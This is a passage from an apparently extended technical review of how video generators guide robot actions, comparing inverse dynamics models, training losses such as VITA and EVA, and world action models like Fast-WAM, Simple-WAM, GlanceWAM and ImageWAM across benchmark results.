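The conversion step probably doesn't explain this difference. The hand-tracking software reproduced 97.1% of real recorded successes, and the IDM for robot videos reproduced 95.7%. A likelier reason is that generators depict hands more consistently because web video contains far more hands than robot arms.

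In one failure, the video shows the fingers merely touching an object, which rises anyway. In others, the generated arm changes shape, so its gripper reaches the target in the video, but a real arm with the same joint angles would put its gripper somewhere else. Fine-tuning Cosmos on 50 robot recordings per task reduced such distortions, and success rose from 10% to 40% at putting a cup on a plate and from 0% to 20% at the drawer task.

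*KineBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removed the learned IDM from the test. Its software finds the gripper in each generated frame, estimates the gripper's distance from the camera and fits the manufacturer's 3D model to it to recover its position and orientation, which a simulated robot then follows. On tasks that a learned IDM hadn't trained on, this method's position error was 1.5 to 3 centimetres, compared with around ten centimetres for the IDM. Its rotation error was still about ten degrees, enough to spoil precise work.

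Even with the better measurement, a 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 model fine-tuned on the benchmark's tasks succeeded only 56.3% of the time. Two commercial generators without fine-tuning reached 14.1% and 6.6%. On related tasks that were not in the training set, Wan2.2 fell to 11.9%, while the smaller CogVideoX scored 57.8%. The near-zero results in Zhao and colleagues' tests therefore do not hold for every generator on every new task.

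### Training the generator through a frozen IDM

To the usual video loss, which treats all pixels alike, Zhao and colleagues added one that depends on how an error changes the action. During training, they pass the generated frame $\hat o_{t+i}$ through AoE together with the current frame $o_t$ and compare the result with two targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VITA}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| f(o_t, \hat o_{t+i}) - f(o_t, o_{t+i}) \big\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\big\| f(o_t, \hat o_{t+i}) - v^\star \big\|^2$$

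Here $f$ is AoE's output, $o_{t+i}$ is the recorded future frame and $v^\star$ is the correct output given the recorded action. VITA stands for "vision-to-action". The first term penalizes generated frames that lead to a different action than the recorded frame does, and the second penalizes those that lead to an incorrect action. AoE's weights stay frozen, but the error signal passes back through AoE to the generator.

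A small error $\Delta o$ in the frame raises the first term by about

$$\Delta o^\top\, \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top J\big]\, \Delta o$$

where $J$ measures how strongly each pixel affects AoE's output. An error on the wall therefore costs almost nothing, and the same error on the gripper costs a lot.

With this loss, the success rate on LIBERO rose from 0.3% to 47.0% for Wan2.2 and from 0.4% to 51.7% for Cosmos, close to the 57.0% for recorded video. On the hard RoboTwin setting, Wan2.2 reached 40.4% and Cosmos reached 36.4%.

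The generator was trained with AoE, which also recovered the actions in the test, so the generator might have learned to make videos that work only with AoE. Zhao and colleagues checked this on LIBERO-Plus by recovering the actions with other IDMs. Success rose from 1.8% to 26.8% with VERA's Jacobian design and from 0.9% to 30.8% with DreamGen's IDM. These gains are similar to the rise from 0.5% to 29.9% with AoE, so the improvement is mostly in the video itself.

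But VITA also puts action information into the generator. The second term uses recorded actions directly, and AoE adds what it learned from thousands of hours of recordings with actions. The 47.0% shows that a generator can learn to make executable videos of unseen tasks, but the 0.3% suggests that training on video alone had not already given the generator this ability.

The method also needs a good inverse dynamics model. When Zhao and colleagues used VITA to train LingBot-VA, with AoE as the inverse dynamics model, VITA's loss made the robot perform worse if AoE had trained on 3,500 hours of data or less, and better if it had trained on 5,000 hours or more. Updating AoE along with LingBot-VA removed most of the benefit of a better-trained AoE.

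### Rewarding smooth motion

EVA, from March 2026, uses a frozen IDM in a weaker way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, call the mismatch between generated motion and what a robot can do the "executability gap". Their reward never compares the recovered commands with recorded ones. It only measures whether the commands are smooth and within the robot's limits:

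$$R = -\big(\lambda_j P_j + \lambda_\alpha P_\alpha + \lambda_v P_v + \lambda_a P_a\big)$$

$P_j$ penalises jerk, meaning sudden changes in acceleration, and $P_\alpha$ penalises large accelerations. $P_v$ and $P_a$ penalise speeds and accelerations beyond the robot's limits, and the $\lambda$ values are weights. For each prompt, the generator makes eight videos, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In simulation, this training took about six days on eight GPUs.

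The generator had trained on demonstrations of the 21 RoboTwin tasks in the test, so it started at a much higher level than the generators Zhao and colleagues tested. People rated 210 generated videos, and a simulated robot made 1,050 attempts with each version.

| | Before EVA (%) | After EVA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arm keeps its shape and moves plausibly | 70.5 | 91.4 |
| Contact and object motion look plausible | 83.3 | 86.2 |
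| No visible fault and task complete in the video | 68.1 | 83.8 |
| Robot completes the task | 45.8 | 52.3 |

EVA improved the arm's appearance far more than the robot's success rate. Some of the gain in success reflects a real improvement in the video, since a second IDM not used in training showed almost the same gain, from 43.5% to 49.7%. But the reward doesn't measure whether the gripper is in the right place, and Zhao and colleagues found that the most damaging errors occur at contact. Liu and colleagues also found in KineBench that fully fine-tuned generators already produced smooth motion and failed mainly for other reasons.

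Smoothing the IDM's output commands doesn't work as a substitute for EVA. On three tasks, smoothing changed the success rate from 53.0% to 51.7%, while EVA reached 65.0%. This suggests that jerky commands often result from a badly generated arm in the video, which smoothing can't repair.

A robot that barely moves also gets a high smoothness score. When Wang and colleagues trained the generator for too long, it began to produce nearly motionless videos and smooth motions with the wrong contacts. They limited how far the generator could depart from its original behaviour and stopped training when people saw no further improvement in validation videos.

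### Why VERA's developers blamed the IDM

*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* reaches almost the opposite conclusion about VERA, attributing the robot's failures on simple instructions to the IDM because the generated videos showed the task being completed. That evidence can be unreliable, as the one success among 200 Wan2.2 videos shows, so some of the errors may have begun in the video. Running VERA's IDM on recorded successes at the same real tasks would help to settle this.

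This can't be the whole explanation, because VERA still succeeded 60% of the time on those instructions. Its videos must have been far more executable than the ones in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

The training data is the most likely reason. VERA's planner had trained on DROID, which shows the same type of arm handling many objects in many places, and its test tasks were simple pushes and pick-ups. Zhao and colleagues used a narrower set of simulated scenes and removed the test tasks from it. When they gave the generators demonstrations of the target tasks, most of the gap closed.

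| Demonstrations per target task | Cosmos, success (%) | Wan2.2, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 29.6 | 25.2 |
| 50 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 55.6 | 53.0 |

Recorded video scored 57.2% on the same trials. However, training a generator on the task isn't always enough. Generators trained on LIBERO's own tasks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scenes, cameras or wording. The variety of DROID's data may have protected VERA from a similar drop.

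VERA also replans after every four frames, whereas Zhao and colleagues generated their videos from the initial picture, which leaves less room for recovery.

The IDM's design seems less important. On LIBERO-Plus, the Jacobian design succeeded 55.5% of the time with recorded video but only 1.8% with ordinary Wan2.2 video, even though it had trained on data from the test setting. A poor IDM can still make a good video fail when executed, as the ten-centimetre errors in KineBench show. The two diagnoses are compatible if a generator trained on plenty of relevant robot video makes mostly usable plans, so that the IDM's precision becomes the limit, while a generator in an unfamiliar setting gets the contact geometry wrong, so that even a precise IDM would fail.

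### When the video shows good luck

A perfect generator and a perfect IDM can still lead to a poor choice if the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a robot can get a sponge into a bin in two ways. Action A, placing it, succeeds 90% of the time. Action B, throwing it, succeeds 10% of the time. Both are equally common in the data, and the developers train the generator only on the successful recordings. The share of those recordings that show action A is

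$$P(A \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

The generator therefore shows the robot placing the sponge in 90% of its videos and throwing it in the other 10%. Every video ends with the sponge in the bin, and the IDM recovers the right command each time. The robot then succeeds

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

or 82% of the time, when always placing the sponge would succeed 90% of the time. The videos of throws are accurate pictures of something that can happen, but throwing usually has a different result.

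Conditioning on success does help, since copying all the data would succeed only 50% of the time. In general, if a fraction $q_a$ of the data shows action $a$ and that action succeeds with probability $s_a$, the robot's success rate is

$$\frac{\sum_a q_a s_a^2}{\sum_a q_a s_a}$$

This is never worse than copying the data, but it matches the best action's success rate only if every action in the successful recordings is equally good. The loss depends heavily on who made the data. If skilled operators place the sponge 99% of the time, the robot succeeds 89.9% of the time and loses almost nothing. If throws are nine times as common as placements, it succeeds only 50% of the time. The loss also grows over long tasks. With five such choices in a row, the robot in the original example succeeds 37% of the time, compared with 59% if it always chose the best action.

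Generating several videos and picking the most convincing one doesn't solve the problem, because a lucky throw looks as successful on video as a careful placement. Replanning after a failure helps only if the robot can try again, which it can with a dropped sponge but not with a broken egg.

Luck can't be the main cause of the failures that Zhao and colleagues measured, because replaying the recorded actions usually worked. Luck is a greater risk with mixed data, such as web clips of trick shots.

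Two papers from 2022 analysed this problem in policies that are given a desired result and output actions without generating video. *You Can't Count on Luck*, by Paster, McIlraith and Ba, proposed grouping recorded attempts by what the agent did, using a representation trained to leave out chance events, and labelling each group with its average result. In the sponge example, every placement gets the label 90% and every throw gets 10%, whether or not the sponge landed in the bin, so a policy asked for 90% will always place the sponge.

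Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, in *Dichotomy of Control*, summarise the future in a code $z$ and restrict what the code can contain:

$$I(s_{t+1};\, z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad I(r_t;\, z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0$$

$I$ is mutual information, $h_t$ is everything observed so far, $a_t$ is the action, $s_{t+1}$ is the next state and $r_t$ is the reward. Once the history and the action are known, the code must provide no further information about the next state or reward. The code can therefore specify a throw but not whether it lands. A separate network estimates the average result for each code, and the policy follows the code with the highest estimate.

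A video system could do the same with an action-conditioned simulator by simulating each motion several times and comparing the average results. All of these remedies require recordings of failures, which the Large Video Planner dataset excludes.

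## Whether the robot needs the finished picture: experiments that remove it

If a robot acts without generating a video, it can't be misled by a faulty one or helped by a lucky one. Skipping the video also saves most of a world action model's computing time, because the network has far more video tokens than action tokens to denoise. Whether the robot loses anything depends on why video prediction helps. The action part may use the generated future to work out which movements lead there, or training on video may just give the network better internal features, which the action part could use without a generated future.

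Most world action models train on video and also generate it at run time, so their success rates can't show whether the training or the generation explains their performance. Several teams have now trained nearly identical networks that differ in only one of these respects.

### Fast-WAM keeps the training and drops the video

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, March 2026) tested both explanations on one network, which joins the 5-billion-parameter video model Wan2.2 to a 1-billion-parameter action network. During training, the video part learns to predict nine frames and the action part learns to predict the 32 actions for the same stretch of time. Both can attend to the current frame, but the action tokens can't attend to the future frames. At run time the software therefore omits the future frames, runs the video part once on the current frame, and uses the resulting features to denoise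 the actions.

Yuan and colleagues compared this design with two versions that generate the future at run time, and with a copy of Fast-WAM trained without the video loss.

| Success (%) | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Video and actions denoised together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Video first, then actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
| Fast-WAM without the video loss | 83.8 | 93.5 |

Removing the generated future raised or lowered success by about one point at most. Removing the video loss from training lowered success by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO. The network trained without that loss still started from Wan's weights, so it lacked only the further video training on the robot demonstrations.

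The pattern was stronger on a real robot that had to fold a towel. Without the video loss, the robot succeeded 10% of the time, far less often than with any of the three versions that had it. The video-first version succeeded most often of the three, but it took 810 milliseconds to compute each action chunk, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM. π0.5, a VLA pretrained on large amounts of robot data, did better than all of them. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be valuable mainly during training.

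Some RoboTwin tasks show much larger differences than the averages do. In clean scenes, Fast-WAM succeeded 62% of the time at opening a microwave, compared with 3% for the version that denoised video and actions together. The rates were 90% and 52% for pressing a stapler, and 71% and 50% for putting a can in a basket. On the other 47 tasks, the joint version averaged slightly more than one point higher. Generating future video seems to have hurt badly on a few tasks and helped a little on the rest.

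In *GigaWorld-Policy*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on four real tasks, including sweeping up trash and stacking bowls. Their action tokens can't attend to future frames either, although the future frames can attend to the actions. The average score was 0.83 with video prediction in training and 0.60 without it. When they let the action tokens attend to future frames, the score was 0.81. With 20 trials per task, the difference between 0.83 and 0.81 is less than two trials out of 80.

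These tests mostly used tasks and conditions that the networks had trained on. Even RoboTwin's randomised scenes resembled the training data, because 25,000 of the 27,500 demonstrations came from randomised scenes. The tests therefore don't show whether a generated future helps when tasks or conditions differ from those in training.

### The same comparison under unfamiliar conditions

Six months later, *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with tests designed to answer that question. The experiments used Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings and changed only the attention mask. In one version, the action tokens could attend to the future tokens during denoising. In the other, they could attend only to the current frame, and the software dropped the future tokens at run time.

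They tested each version in four ways besides the standard LIBERO test:

- They ran the trained network on LIBERO-Plus's altered versions of the tasks.
- They retrained it with ten demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50.
- They trained it on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and tested it on the fourth, rotating so that each group was held out once.
- They repeated the held-out test after also training the video part on videos of the held-out tasks, without any action labels.

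| Success (%) | Attends to the future | Current frame only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 97.75 | 96.85 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72 | 53.75 |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95 | 88.50 |
| Held-out tasks | 6.25 | 2.10 |
| Held-out tasks, after action-free video | 69.90 | 5.90 |

On familiar tasks, shown in the first row, the versions differ by less than a point, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' result. From that test alone, it would be reasonable to stop attending to the future. But the version that attends to it does better in every other row.

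On LIBERO-Plus, the gap was widest when the researchers reworded the instructions (94.8% against 73.3%) and narrowest when they changed the background (54.7% against 52.0%). So making the network robust to a changed background wasn't the main way that access to the future helped.

The gap is largest in the last row, where training on videos of the held-out tasks raised success by 63.65 points in the version that gives the action part predicted movement, and by 3.80 points in the version that gives it only features of the current frame. This is probably because the video part learned from the videos what movement each new instruction calls for. An action part that can already turn predicted movement into commands can use this knowledge immediately. One that gets only features of the current frame still has to learn which commands go with the new instruction, and the videos contain no commands.

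The held-out tasks still shared a robot and many basic movements with the training tasks. After training on the action-free video, the future-attending version succeeded about 95% of the time on the groups that vary layout and objects, but 57.6% on the group that varies goals and 31.8% on the long tasks. On ten held-out RoboTwin tasks, it succeeded 47.3% of the time and the current-frame version 4.8%. LingBot-VA, which predicts a block of video before its actions, succeeded only 1.1% of the time on those tasks, so access to a predicted future isn't enough by itself.

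Other teams have reported the same weakness in models that act without predicting the future. *Faster-WAM* (2026) concludes that features of the future are essential at run time when conditions differ from training, and *iWAM* (2026) found that designs like Fast-WAM generalise worse.

### One pass over pure noise

The two versions differ in whether the action part has access to future tokens at all, and also in whether the network cleans those tokens up. Let $y_0$ be the latents of the current frame and $y^{(s)}$ the latents of the future frames, which are pure noise at $s=0$ and clean at $s=1$. The video part $\Phi$ turns them into features $c_k$ for the action part at its $k$-th denoising step:

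$$c_k = \Phi\big(y_0,\, y^{(s_k)}\big),\quad s_k \text{ rising from } 0 \text{ towards } 1 \qquad\text{or}\qquad c_k = \Phi(y_0)$$

The first expression describes the version with the future and the second the version without it.

Zhou and colleagues separated the two differences with a test on the trained version that includes the future. They ran its video part for only the first few of the usual ten steps, then kept the features fixed while the action part finished its own denoising. They didn't retrain anything, and they tested only on LIBERO-Spatial, the group of tasks that varies layout.

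With a single pass, the future tokens are still pure noise when the video part processes them. Even so, the single-pass version beat the current-frame version by 26.44 points under the LIBERO-Plus changes, by 8.2 with ten demonstrations, by 13.4 on held-out tasks, and by 89.8 on held-out tasks after training on action-free video. Nine more passes never added more than 1.8 points, and under the LIBERO-Plus changes they lowered success by at least 1.62 points.

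It may seem odd that noise could help a robot choose its actions. The flow-matching loss suggests an explanation. From pure noise, a video model's best prediction points towards the average of all the videos that fit the request. With $z_0$ for the noise, $z_1$ for the real video and $c$ for the current frame and the instruction, that prediction is

$$u^\star(z_0, 0, c) = \mathbb{E}\big[z_1 - z_0 \mid z_0, c\big] = \mathbb{E}[z_1 \mid c] - z_0$$

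To make its prediction, the network has to compute the average of the videos that fit its input. If those videos are similar, as they are in demonstrations of one task, the average is a blurred but useful forecast. The action part receives features from the middle of this computation, so the forecast can affect the actions before any of it appears in a denoised frame.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens help only by giving the network more room to compute. They replaced the noise with zeros, or with tokens whose values the network learned in training, and still trained the video part on ordinary video prediction. All the results are for LIBERO-Spatial.

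| Success (%) | Noise | Learned tokens | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus changes | 87.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Few demonstrations | 97.8 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Held-out tasks, after action-free video | 97.2 | 10.6 | 9.8 |

Replacing the noisy video tokens with zeros or learned tokens cut success on held-out tasks from 97.2% to about 10%, close to the 6.2% that the current-frame version scored on the same tasks. The noisy tokens therefore do more than give the network extra room to compute. Zhou and colleagues point out that Wan was pretrained to denoise noisy video tokens, never with zeros or learned tokens in their place. The replacements probably fail because they don't trigger the forecast that the network learned to make from noise.

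### Simple-WAM

Zhou and colleagues built Simple-WAM based on this finding. It fills the future tokens with noise, runs the video part once, and reuses the resulting features for all ten action steps. If a video pass takes $C_{\text{vid}}$ compute and an action step takes $C_{\text{act}}$, this reduces the compute for an action chunk from $10\,C_{\text{vid}} + 10\,C_{\text{act}}$ to $C_{\text{vid}} + 10\,C_{\text{act}}$.

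Training also changes: half the time, the future tokens are pure noise, as they will be on the robot, and the other half follows the usual mixture of noise levels. When the researchers used pure noise every time, success on held-out LIBERO-Spatial tasks after training on action-free video fell from 97.2% to 83.4%. Learning to generate complete videos evidently helps the policy, even though the robot never generates one when it acts.

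| | Current frame only | Full denoising | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus (%) | 53.8 | 67.7 | 79.5 |
| Held-out LIBERO tasks, after video (%) | 5.9 | 69.9 | 73.6 |
| Held-out RoboTwin tasks, after video (%) | 4.8 | 47.3 | 44.5 |
| Time per action chunk (ms) | 62.0 | 286.9 | 74.7 |

Simple-WAM even beat full denoising on LIBERO-Plus. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar view corrupts the generated video, a problem Simple-WAM avoids by leaving the tokens as noise. The different training schedule also accounts for some of the gain. The VLA π0.5 scored higher still, at 84.4%, helped by its pretraining on robot data.

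The team also trained all three versions on four tasks with a real two-armed robot, using 200 demonstrations per task. The scores are the average share of each task's sub-goals that the robot completed in 30 trials.

| Score on the real robot (%) | Current frame only | Full denoising | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 87.6 | 87.0 | 85.3 |
| Changed lighting, layout or background | 25.2 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
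| 50 demonstrations per task | 37.2 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| Held-out task | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Held-out task, after action-free video | 10.0 | 68.9 | 87.8 |

In familiar conditions, the current-frame version was nominally the best of the three, but it fell far behind under every change that the other versions could handle. On the held-out task, Store in Order, Simple-WAM's score rose from 2.2 to 87.8 after training on video without actions. The gain is impressive, but it comes from a single task, which, judging by the names, may recombine two of the trained ones, Store the Blocks and Move in Order.

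Zhou and colleagues caution that their conclusions rest on a 5-billion-parameter video model without pretraining on robot data. The results may not hold for larger models or for models with such pretraining. The noise experiments cover only one group of LIBERO tasks.

### Why a cleaner video can be worse

An earlier system, *mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach and colleagues, 2025), had already produced good actions from video that was still noise. The researchers adapted a 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model to robot video, froze it, and trained a separate action network on the features from one of its middle layers. During training, they varied the noise levels of the video and the actions independently, so the user can choose at run time how far to denoise the video.

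Pai and colleagues tried a range of noise levels on four simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. They report the highest average success rate, 46.9%, with the video left as pure noise, although their graph's caption gives the peak as an intermediate level. Choosing the best level for each task raised the average to 56.3%. This figure is probably too high, because they chose the levels using the test results. The percentages are consistent with 24 trials per task, which would make the gain on block stacking, from 12.5% to 29.2%, four extra successes.

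In another test, the action network received features from recorded videos of the task being done. Success was nearly perfect, even when the video model hadn't been adapted to robot footage. The action network worked when the video was correct, so most failures with generated video came from the video generator.

Another measurement shows how much denoising would help if the predicted future were always correct. Pai and colleagues added different amounts of noise to recorded videos and measured the error in the predicted actions. The error was lowest at about 40% noise. It was higher with pure noise, and it rose sharply as the video became almost clean.

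They offer two explanations for why a cleaner video can be worse. The first is that the action network, like LingBot-VA's, trains on recorded futures, so leaving some noise in a generated video hides mistakes that were absent from the network's training data. The second is that a video model has little denoising left to do when its input is almost clean, so its hidden features carry less information about movement. The test with recorded videos supports the second explanation, because those videos contain no generator mistakes and the error still rose. The first is also needed to explain why 40% noise beat pure noise with recorded videos but not with generated ones.

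This makes pure noise a sensible default. It needs only one pass through the video model, which takes 0.47 seconds on an H200 GPU for three seconds of actions, according to Pai and colleagues. With pure noise, the system scored 72.0% and 93.0% on two real tasks using a pair of 16-joint hands. An ordinary policy that also had wrist cameras scored 42.6% and 74.1%.

### One frame from three seconds ahead

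*GlanceWAM* gives the action part only one generated frame at a time. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) argue that most world action models do not look far enough ahead. An action chunk in their system lasts 0.8 seconds, during which the scene barely changes. They therefore generate a frame about three seconds ahead, keep it as latents and reuse it for about four chunks. The action part also receives how much time remains until the moment the frame shows. Computing a chunk takes 48 milliseconds, and the system generates the next frame in the background.

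On RoboCasa's 24 kitchen tasks, the system succeeded 72.2% of the time. A version with the same video model, data and amount of training, but no generated frame, succeeded 64.4%. The test kitchens and objects did not appear in training, so this result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that a predicted future helps in unfamiliar conditions.

The frame itself accounts for slightly less than the full 7.8 points, because taking features from four layers of the video model instead of one contributed 0.7. Training the version without the frame to predict further ahead raised its result to 65.7%. The single-layer version with the frame reached 71.5%, about six points higher.

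Success rose from 66.3% with a frame 1.4 seconds ahead to 71.6% at 3 seconds, and was similar at 3.8 seconds (71.1%). A comparison that uses only very short predictions could therefore miss most of the benefit.

Wang and colleagues then set the frame's tokens to zero in the trained system, and success fell from 71.5% to 61.6%. The drop confirms that the policy depends on the frame, but it overstates what the frame adds. Giving the wrong time offset with the correct frame lowered success almost as much, to 61.8%. A trained network can fail because one of its inputs no longer makes sense, so the comparison with a separately trained network is the better measure.

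The predicted frame doesn't have to be sharp. The policy succeeded 71.2% of the time with one denoising step, 71.5% with ten and 69.8% with 30. One full step from pure noise gives only the blurred forecast described above. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy uses the coarse layout, such as where the gripper and the mug should end up.

GlanceWAM passes this forecast back through the network as if it were a real frame, a step that Simple-WAM skips. The two systems use different video models and benchmarks, so we can't tell from their scores whether that step is worthwhile.

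On five real-robot tasks, GlanceWAM averaged 79.2%, compared with 69.6% for π0.5 and 48.0% for Fast-WAM, after all three trained on the same 50 demonstrations per task. GlanceWAM and Fast-WAM also differ in their video models and sizes, so this result is weaker evidence that the generated frame helps than the RoboCasa comparison is. At picking up a three-centimetre cube, GlanceWAM scored 58% and π0.5 scored 72%. The cube covers only one or two latent positions, and the forecast is too coarse to guide the fingers onto it.

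### An image editor in place of a video generator

If one blurred frame is enough, the model that makes it may not need to be a video generator. In *ImageWAM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (June 2026) replaced the video generator with an image-editing model, which changes a picture according to an instruction such as "make the door red". They argue that this is close to what a robot needs, because a task instruction also describes a change to the current scene. An editor doesn't have to predict every moment between the current scene and the changed one, or use capacity to keep the motion smooth.

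ImageWAM works in four steps:

1. The editing model receives the current camera picture and the task instruction.
2. It makes one denoising pass towards the picture the camera should record at the end of the action chunk.
3. The software saves the keys and values from every layer of that pass. These are the numbers that other tokens use in attention: a token's key determines how strongly others attend to it, and its value is the information they receive.
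4. The action network attends to these saved numbers while it denoises the action chunk.

The robot never completes the edited picture or turns it into pixels. Zhang and colleagues' main version uses the 4-billion-parameter FLUX.2.

| | Fast-WAM | ImageWAM |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin (%) | 91.83 | 93.38 |
| LIBERO (%) | 97.6 | 98.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus (%) | 51.5 | 83.1 |
| Four real two-armed tasks (%) | 79.0 | 84.5 |
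| Time per action chunk (ms) | 302 | 263 |

The video-first version of Fast-WAM, which generates the whole video, took 1,081 milliseconds on the same GPU, about four times as long as ImageWAM. ImageWAM is only 13% faster than ordinary Fast-WAM, which also skips the video.

ImageWAM's lead over Fast-WAM is small on the standard benchmarks and large on LIBERO-Plus, but the two systems differ in several ways. ImageWAM uses a different pretrained model, and its action network has access to features of a predicted future, which Fast-WAM's lacks. Simple-WAM reached 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus with a video model, so much of ImageWAM's advantage may come from access to a predicted future. ImageWAM's score also depends on the editing model. It scored 71.8% with OmniGen2, 71.2% with Ovis-U1, and 85.2% with a larger FLUX.2.

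Zhang and colleagues also retrained the image-generating part of the editing model on the robot demonstrations and froze the parts that interpret the instruction. For each recorded moment, the retrained part learned to predict the real camera frame at the end of the action chunk, while the action network learned the matching actions. The features that guide the robot therefore reflect both FLUX.2's training in image editing and its training on demonstrations of this robot doing these tasks, so the success rates don't show how much an unmodified image editor would have contributed.

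The range of the demonstrations still limits what the robot can do. When Zhang and colleagues trained ImageWAM only on RoboTwin's clean scenes, it succeeded 84.4% of the time in clean scenes and 18.3% in randomised ones.

### How much of the picture the robot uses

In these joint networks, the robot doesn't need a finished picture. On familiar tasks, it can do about as well without any forecast at run time if the network was trained on video prediction. When the scene, the wording or the task changes, a forecast helps considerably, but a rough forecast in the network's internal features is usually enough.

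More recent designs try to keep only the useful part of the forecast. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) replaces future frames with a compact code for the intended movement and reports much better results than Fast-WAM. *Bind-WAM* (2026) predicts a future only when it is uncertain which object the instruction refers to.

None of this applies to a system like VERA, whose separate IDM gets information about the task only from the generated frames. Finished pictures may still be useful in joint networks. The near-perfect results with recorded futures in mimic-video suggest that more denoising could help if generators made fewer mistakes.

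## Does the image generator already contain the plan?

In a robot with a separate inverse dynamics model (IDM), the instruction can affect the robot's actions only through the generated frames. These robots are therefore the best ones for testing the claim that the generator contains the plan. That claim can mean four things.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Depiction: the frames show a course of action that does the task | Every step in the video is possible, and the last one reaches the goal |
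| Sufficiency: the frames carry enough information to do the task | A robot completes the task with an IDM that never trained on tasks |
| Early commitment: the network settles on a course of action before it draws the details | The route appears early in denoising, and interfering with it there changes the finished video |
| Pursuit: the system keeps working towards the goal | It changes course when the world departs from the video |

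A film of someone making tea shows how much these claims differ. It depicts a course of action, and a good IDM might recover the movements from it, but the film won't change if the real kettle is empty.

### What a generator can depict

There is good evidence that video generators can depict short everyday actions. In Large Video Planner's tests, about four in ten of Wan 2.1's videos showed the task being completed, even without adaptation.

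In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on problems that need more thought. They gave it a picture and a written instruction, with no extra training, and analysed 18,384 videos across 62 informal tasks and seven measured ones. In the maze task, a red circle has to slide along white corridors to a green circle, and software checks that it never crosses a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the five-by-five mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

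Allowing ten attempts makes both models look more reliable than they are. If all the mazes were equally hard, a 78% success rate within ten attempts would mean about 14% per attempt. The true rate per attempt is higher if some mazes are easier than others.

The video generator may not have found every solution itself. Google's interface uses a language model to rewrite each instruction, and Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that the rewriter solved the Sudoku puzzles. This is less likely for mazes, because they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably work out the route from the picture alone.

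Google's image editor, Nano Banana, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes, though it failed completely on irregular ones. An editor produces a single picture of the solution, without showing the moves in order. A model can therefore sometimes find a route without simulating it frame by frame, which fits ImageWAM's use of an editor to guide a robot.

Stricter tests give much worse results. *ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a puzzle as solved only if every move obeys the rules and the video ends at the goal. It uses Sokoban, where a character pushes boxes onto targets, FlowFree, where the player connects matching dots, and two sets of planning tasks. On samples of 20 to 30 puzzles per benchmark, Veo 3.1 solved 5% of the Sokoban puzzles and none of the others. Seedance 2.5, ByteDance's generator, solved between 0% and 20%, depending on the benchmark. The scores were this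 low even though the checkers excused minor errors by these two models. Some videos ended with roughly the right picture after a series of forbidden moves.

One of the planning sets, RoboTwin-Plan, shows a simulated two-armed robot rearranging blocks, solving the Tower of Hanoi and sorting by colour. The unadapted Wan2.2 solved none of these problems. After training on 10,000 examples, a version that generates all frames at once solved 42.6%. A version that generates the video one segment at a time and ends it with a red-bordered frame solved 73.9%. Training this version on corrections to its own mistakes raised the figure to 78.0%.

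The improved model also solved 74% of Sokoban puzzles with four boxes, although it had trained on at most three. This suggests that it had learned rules and not just memorised solutions, but it learned them from worked examples. Software judged the RoboTwin-Plan videos and no robot executed them, so the results are evidence only of how well the model can depict a plan.

### The argument from an IDM without goals

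The strongest argument that the video contains the plan relies on an IDM that was never trained on a task and never receives an instruction. If a table holds eight objects and the robot always fetches the one named in the instruction, the IDM could not have chosen the object, so the choice must have come through the frames.

Information theory makes this precise. Let $\ell$ be the instruction, $x_0$ the current frame, $V$ the generated video and $A$ the actions. If the IDM receives only $x_0$ and $V$, then

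$$I(\ell;\, A \mid x_0) \;\le\; I(\ell;\, V \mid x_0)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The actions can't carry more information about the instruction than the video does. Choosing among eight equally likely objects takes three bits, so a robot that always chooses correctly shows that the video carried at least three bits about the instruction.

The inequality applies to which task the robot does, not how skilfully it does it. An IDM trained on demonstrations could still grasp a mug competently from a video that only vaguely indicates it, using what it learned in training. Goal-free training removes that possibility, so the argument needs both conditions. It also needs a scene in which several tasks make sense. If the table holds only a cup and a plate, the first frame is almost enough to identify the task.

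Few experiments meet all these conditions. AnyPos trained its IDM on goal-free data and completed simple tasks on a real robot. GVF-TAPE, whose pose estimator was also trained on random motion, succeeded in 66.8% of trials in the LIBERO group that varies the goal. That group is the most informative because its tasks share a scene, so the robot can't tell from the first frame which task to do. VERA generated different videos for different instructions from the same starting image, but it trained its IDMs mostly on recordings of tasks.

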